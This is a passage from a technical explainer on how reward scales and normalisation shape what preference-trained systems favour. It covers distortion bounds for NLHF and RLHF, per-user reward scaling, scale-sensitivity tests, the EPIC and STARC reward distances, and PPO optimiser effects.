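*Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF) achieves this limit. It uses win rates directly instead of fitting a reward. Two players each choose a policy, and each player's payoff is the margin by which people prefer their policy's responses. The trained policy is an equilibrium strategy, so no allowed policy beats it more than half the time on average. It therefore wins at least half its comparisons with the policy that has the highest average utility. Because the sigmoid's slope is limited, its own average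 utility must then be at least 1/*D* of that policy's.

The bounds for the two methods are:

- NLHF: the distortion is never above *D*, with or without a limit on the KL divergence from the reference policy.
- RLHF without a KL limit: the distortion is never above *D*², but with three or more responses its worst case is worse than NLHF's. For large *k* it is at least about *k*, twice NLHF's.
- RLHF with a KL limit: the worst case grows exponentially with *k*. It has no upper limit if developers may choose which responses to pair in any way they like.

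DPO has the same bounds as RLHF in this analysis. The next table converts *D* and *D*² into the share of the highest possible average utility that each method guarantees:

| *k* | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | NLHF | RLHF, no KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 92% | 85% |
| 4.6 | 99% | 43% | 18% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 20% | 4% |

Gölz and colleagues consider NLHF's distortion of 2.34, in the middle row, a reasonable guarantee. Low sharpness helps because an unlimited number of noisy choices reveals how strong preferences are, while perfectly consistent choices do not.

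These figures describe the worst-case population, so they don't show which method does better on ordinary data. In the example with X, Y and Z, RLHF without a KL limit always gives Y, which has an average utility of 0.7. NLHF always gives X, which a majority prefers to each of the other responses but which has an average utility of 0.6. When there are two responses, both methods choose the same one, and it can be the one with the lower average utility.

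RLHF's exponential losses also arise only with unusual data. Suppose *k* is 10, and one person in 5,000 values response B at 1 and A and C at 0. Everyone else values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. The reference policy produces A and B almost half the time each and C almost never, and a KL limit prevents training from making C common. The trained policy should choose A, whose average utility is 0.1 against 0.0002 for B. But B beats C slightly more often than A does, 0.025 per cent of the time against 0.022. If comparisons with C are at least about 21,000 times as common as comparisons between A and B, the fitted reward model ranks B above A, and people get one five-hundredth of the utility they could have had. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when developers sample the compared responses from the reference policy.

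Distortion is a ratio, so it also depends on where the zero of utility is set. In the example of an unavoidable loss, adding 0.5 to every utility leaves every choice unchanged but reduces the ratio from 5 to 1.07. A distortion of 5 is therefore alarming only if a utility of 0 means that a response is worthless.

A policy can do well on average and still serve one group badly. In the example with X, Y and Z, NLHF gives 40 per cent of people their least preferred response every time. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that NLHF's guarantee doesn't extend to subgroups, and studies how to give the same guarantee to several overlapping groups at once. Learning a separate policy for every combination of *K* groups could require solving up to 2ᴷ learning problems.

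Asking people to rank more than two responses can reveal differences that don't show up in pairwise comparisons. In the example where every pair splits evenly, suppose people rank A and two other responses by repeatedly choosing the best one left, with the same noise as before. A comes first about 34 per cent of the time, second 31 per cent and last 34 per cent, instead of a third each, which shows that A divides people. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that, in general, pairwise comparisons can't identify hidden types of annotator, while rankings of three or more responses can. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that DPO needs three-way preferences too.

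### A separate reward for each person

Developers can avoid averaging different tastes by learning a reward for each user. Poddar, Wan and colleagues did this in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) with an encoder, a network that converts a few of a user's comparisons into a short list of numbers. The reward model takes these numbers as an extra input, so it can score the same response differently for different users. On an artificial dataset of pairs on which two simulated users disagreed, it predicted 76 per cent of choices correctly, compared with 47 per cent for a single Bradley–Terry model fitted to both users' choices together.

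Each user's reward has its own scale, however, and Poddar and colleagues found that these scales differed widely. If the KL coefficient is the same for everyone, the policy follows the preferences of a user with large gaps between fitted rewards more closely than those of a user with small gaps, even if both care equally about the answer.

Poddar and colleagues compared four ways of handling these scales in a simulated maze, where users wanted an agent to go to different places:

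- leaving the rewards unscaled
- dividing each user's rewards by their mean
- dividing by the maximum reward
- replacing each reward with the average probability that the user would prefer that state to others in the data.

The probabilities gave the highest success rate, and dividing by the mean performed very badly. On a robot arm task, dividing by the maximum did about as well as the probabilities.

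Dividing rewards by their mean is unsafe because the mean depends on the scale's arbitrary zero. If two responses have rewards of 2 and 1, dividing by their mean of 1.5 gives 1.33 and 0.67. Subtracting 3 from both rewards leaves the predicted choice unchanged, but the mean becomes −1.5 and the results become 0.67 and 1.33, which reverses the preference.

Using probabilities amounts to computing a Borda count for each user. This puts every reward between 0 and 1, but it doesn't give users equal influence. Suppose two responses are compared only with each other. If one user's fitted rewards differ by 1, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. If another user's differ by 10, they are almost exactly 1 and 0. The second user's gap is now about twice the first user's instead of ten times.

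Newer personalised methods still face this problem. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) trains a model to infer a new person's reward from a few comparisons. It gives each type of person a separate reward function but no separate *k*, so how consistently a person chooses still affects the unit of their inferred reward. Raj's method uses numerical ratings, which let a developer estimate each person's slope and offset. This puts predictions on that person's own 0–100 scale, but ten points may still not mean the same to everyone.

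## Testing whether a scale choice has changed what the system prefers

Developers can test how much a system depends on its scales by changing one scale at a time. They can save the raw rewards for a few thousand groups of responses, apply the change, recalculate the totals and advantages, and count how many pairs of responses change order. Only measuring the effect on the trained policy requires new training runs. Before starting those, developers should repeat the original run with several random seeds, because a difference no larger than the spread between the repeats is weak evidence of an effect.

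### Six changes to try

| Change | What should stay the same | Expected change | Likely cause of any other change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply one reward by 10 | Order of responses under that reward; with a single reward, the trained policy too if β also rises tenfold | More movement from the reference policy if β is fixed; more influence in a plain sum | A clipping limit, fixed penalty or optimiser setting in reward units |
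| Add 5 to one reward | Everything, if each complete response gets one reward | Longer attempts, if the system adds 5 at every step | Discounting, an uncentred curve, or division by a mean |
| Replace the reference set | Order of responses under each reward | A new balance between rewards, and between reward and penalty, set by the ratio of old to new standard deviations | Scores that reach a clipping limit |
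| Add or remove a losing option | Order of the other options, if the scale is fixed in advance | Possible reversals, if the scale depends on the available options | Batch figures in a system that should use fixed ones |
| Change the group size | Order of responses under the plain total | A new balance between prompts, if the system divides by the group's standard deviation | Rewards that depend on the rest of the group |
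| Swap one normaliser for another | Order of responses to one prompt, if there is one reward and both normalisers are affine | A new balance between rewards, between prompts, or between reward and penalty | A normaliser that treats responses to one prompt differently |

Because the multiplier of 10 is arbitrary, it helps to find the smallest multiplier that reverses a preference. In the earlier example of a safer answer P and a more helpful answer Q, the system prefers Q when the rewards are simply added, but prefers P once the developer multiplies the safety reward by more than 2. If nobody can explain why the multiplier should be 1 and not 3, the preference for Q results from an arbitrary choice of units.

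Developers can often predict how large a change to expect. If a new reference set doubles a reward's standard deviation, every standardised gap halves, and halving β should restore the original policy. If it doesn't, some other part of the system probably has a fixed size in reward units. When testing group size, developers should keep the total number of responses per update constant, because otherwise a larger group also means more data.

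Another test is to remove the option the system chooses and see what it chooses next. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent whose learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, so its behaviour looks right. If A becomes unavailable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred option.

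In their translation experiments, Ichihara and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. This difference should not change the order of answers within a group. With Dr. GRPO, the judged win rate for translation into Japanese was 16.6 percentage points higher on Qwen and 7.0 points higher on Llama. For translation into Chinese, it was 4.9 points lower on Llama. Leaving out the division also changes how much each prompt counts and how large the updates are, so these results don't show that the system ranks answers differently.

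### What to record

Other people can judge a choice of scale only if developers report:

- Zero: the number they subtract from each reward, and whether it differs between prompts or people.
- Unit: the number they divide by, and whether it changes during training.
- Reference data: which responses supplied these numbers, and which policy wrote them.
- Stated weights: the multipliers in the code, and whether they apply before or after normalisation.
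- Effective weights: the correlation of each reward with the advantage, averaged over many groups, at the start and end of training.
- β in standardised reward units: β divided by the standard deviation of the reward from which the system subtracts the penalty.

For the last item, the most useful standard deviation is the one across responses to the same prompt, because the policy can't choose its prompts. If β is 2 and that standard deviation is 4, the standardised β is 0.5. At the optimum, training then multiplies the odds of a response, relative to one that scores a standard deviation lower, by e², or about 7.4. If β is 0.5 with the same rewards, the standardised β is 0.125 and the factor is about 3,000.

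The same reward weight can affect a system's preferences differently in different settings, even after normalisation. *Building2Building* (2026), a benchmark for controlling heating and cooling, scales its energy penalty by the average power use of a simple baseline controller in the same type of building and climate. It reports results for PPO policies trained with energy weights of 0, 0.5, 1 and 5. In a medium-sized office, the weight had little effect on how far temperatures strayed from their targets, but in a small office, high weights produced a policy that saved power by switching the system off. This may be because average power use doesn't measure how much energy a policy can save, or how much comfort is lost by saving it.

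### EPIC

Training a policy on a learned reward is an expensive way to check that reward, and a bad result may come from the reward or from the training. Gleave's team therefore proposed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which measures the distance between two reward functions without training anything. Its final step takes the two rewards' scores for the same events and computes

√((1 − ρ)/2),

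where ρ is the correlation between the scores. The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

Suppose three options are equally common in the comparison. The rewards (0, 1, 2) and (0, 10, 20) have a correlation of 1, so their distance is 0. The rewards (0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 10) put the options in the same order, but their correlation is 0.91 and their distance is 0.21. This difference matters when results are uncertain. A gamble with a 40 per cent chance of the best option and a 60 per cent chance of the worst is worth 0.8 under (0, 1, 2) and 4 under (0, 1, 10). The middle option is worth 1 under both, so a system that maximises expected reward would choose the middle option under (0, 1, 2) and the gamble under (0, 1, 10).

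Before computing the correlation, EPIC removes potential-based shaping, which can make equivalent rewards look different. It replaces the reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) for taking action *a* in state *s* and arriving in state *s*′ with

*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + E[γ*R*(*s*′, *A*, *S*′) − *R*(*s*, *A*, *S*′) − γ*R*(*S*, *A*, *S*′)].

The capital letters *S*, *A* and *S*′ stand for states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions. Suppose a task has two states with potentials of 0 and 4, the true reward is always 0, and γ is 0.5. Shaping gives a reward of 2 for moving from the low state to the high one, −4 for moving back, 0 for staying low and −2 for staying high. If EPIC draws both states equally often, the reward for moving up becomes 2 − 1.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0. The rewards for the other three transitions also become 0, which recovers the true reward.

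When each complete response gets one reward, subtracting each prompt's mean reward serves the same purpose. Suppose one reward model scores two responses 0 and 1 on each of two prompts, and another scores them 0 and 1 on the first prompt but 10 and 11 on the second. Both models predict the same human choices, but the distance between them is 0.67 with the correlation step alone and 0 when each prompt's mean is subtracted first.

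Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits *regret*, which here means the reward lost, according to reward *A*, by following the best policy for reward *B*. The loss is at most

16*K*‖*R*_A‖₂ × distance/(1 − γ).

‖*R*_A‖₂ measures the overall size of reward *A*. *K* is at least 1 and is larger when the events in the comparison cover the two best policies' behaviour poorly. The bound is loose. For example, if every reward is 1 or −1 and γ is 0.99, no policy can lose more than 200, but the bound is at least 1,600 times the distance, so it guarantees nothing unless the distance is below 0.125.

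The choice of events matters in practice too. In a maze task, Gleave's team measured each reward's distance from the true reward, using events from a random policy, an expert, or a mixture of the two. They then trained policies on each reward and scored them with the true one:

| Reward used in training | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
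| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Learned from an expert's behaviour | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

The researchers designed Mirage to equal the true reward except near one spot, where it gives more reward than the real goal. Random and expert policies rarely go there, so only the mixture exposed the problem. But very broad coverage also has a drawback. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on events unlike those they were trained on, where their scores are inaccurate.

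### STARC

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, propose a family of distances that takes account of how the environment works. It has three steps:

1. Remove shaping, and average each action's reward over its possible next states.
2. Divide each reward by a measure of its size, unless it is zero everywhere.
3. Measure the distance between the results.

One way to carry out the first step is to replace the reward with

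E[*R*(*s*, *a*, *S*′) − *V*(*s*) + γ*V*(*S*′)],

where *S*′ is the next state that the environment produces and *V* is the expected future reward under any fixed policy.

In environments with finitely many states and actions, the STARC distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank every policy in the same order. It also gives an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC gives neither bound and can be positive for two rewards that rank every policy in the same order.

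In the earlier example of an action that succeeds half the time, rewarding only success gives the same average as rewarding only failure. STARC therefore treats the two rewards as equivalent, while EPIC treats them as different. If the chance of success changes, the two rewards favour different behaviour. A STARC distance applies only to the environment in which the developer computed it, so EPIC is safer when the environment may change.

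In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, regret correlated at 0.856 with a STARC distance and 0.778 with EPIC. Estimates from samples were less reliable in a simulated robot-arm task. The estimated STARC distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, although the true distance is 0. The estimate for a random reward was 1.38, so the estimates ranked the two correctly despite the large error for the shaped copy. Developers can allow for this error by first estimating the distance from a reward to a shaped copy of itself.

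### Rewards at distance zero are not interchangeable

EPIC and STARC ignore the unit of reward, but the unit matters when a system adds the reward to something else. Suppose three responses score 0, 1 and 2 for helpfulness and 3, 1.5 and 0 for brevity. The totals are 3, 2.5 and 2, so the first response wins. If the helpfulness scores are multiplied by 10, the totals become 3, 11.5 and 20, and the third response wins. The distance between the two helpfulness rewards is 0, but the correlation step gives a distance of 1, the largest possible, between the two totals. Developers should therefore compare the combined rewards as well as the separate ones.

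A penalty for moving away from the reference policy causes the same problem. Suppose the reference policy gives the three responses 90, 9 and 1 per cent of the time, helpfulness is the only reward, and β is 1. The optimal policy then gives the third response 6 per cent of the time if the scores are 0, 1 and 2, and 99.96 per cent of the time if they are 0, 10 and 20.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step also leaves the distances unchanged, even though it can reverse a preference when tasks vary in length. To detect such a reversal, developers need to include the finished state in the comparison, with the reward it actually receives.

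### When scale affects only the optimiser

Changing the reward scale can alter the result of training even when the objective is equivalent. PPO's critic, for example, learns by reducing squared errors. Multiplying the rewards by 10 multiplies the squared errors by 100, while settings such as the learning rate and the cap on update size stay the same.

The evidence on how often this matters comes mainly from games and simulated control tasks. In *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023) trained PPO with the same settings on 57 Atari games, whose high scores range from 10 points to 89 million. They added techniques from DreamerV3, an agent that *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced to handle many kinds of task without retuning. When rewards were clipped, PPO did about equally well with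 and without the techniques. Without clipping, ordinary PPO did much worse, and the techniques recovered most of the loss. On 35 control tasks whose total rewards all lie between 0 and 1,000, the techniques made PPO slightly worse.

The most useful technique was to have the critic predict sign(*x*) ln(|*x*| + 1) instead of the total reward *x*. This turns 10 into 2.4 and 89 million into 18.3. The agent converts the predictions back, so it still pursues the game's points. However, the critic's estimates become biased when results are uncertain. The runs without clipping are better evidence that scale alone can make PPO fail, because clipping changes the objective as well as the scale.

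*A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared several normalised versions of PPO with an unnormalised one. None of the normalised versions both performed better and was less sensitive to its other settings.

To separate an optimiser effect from a changed objective, developers can score each trained policy on both objectives, including the penalty. Take the earlier example in which the reference policy gives answer B 10 per cent of the time, B's reward is 1 higher than A's, and β is 1. With A's reward at 0, the scores are:

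| Policy | B's share | Score on original objective | Score with rewards tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for original rewards | 23.2% | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Best for tripled rewards | 69.1% | −0.31 | 1.07 |
| Tripled rewards, training stalled | 15% | 0.14 | 0.44 |

Each of the first two policies scores higher than the other on its own objective, which shows that tripling the rewards changed what training favours. The stalled policy scores lower than the first on both objectives, including the one the developer trained it on, so the optimiser failed. Retuning the learning rate or training for longer should move it towards 69.1 per cent. If developers triple β along with the rewards, the two objectives rank all policies in the same order, and any lasting difference between runs comes from the optimiser or chance.
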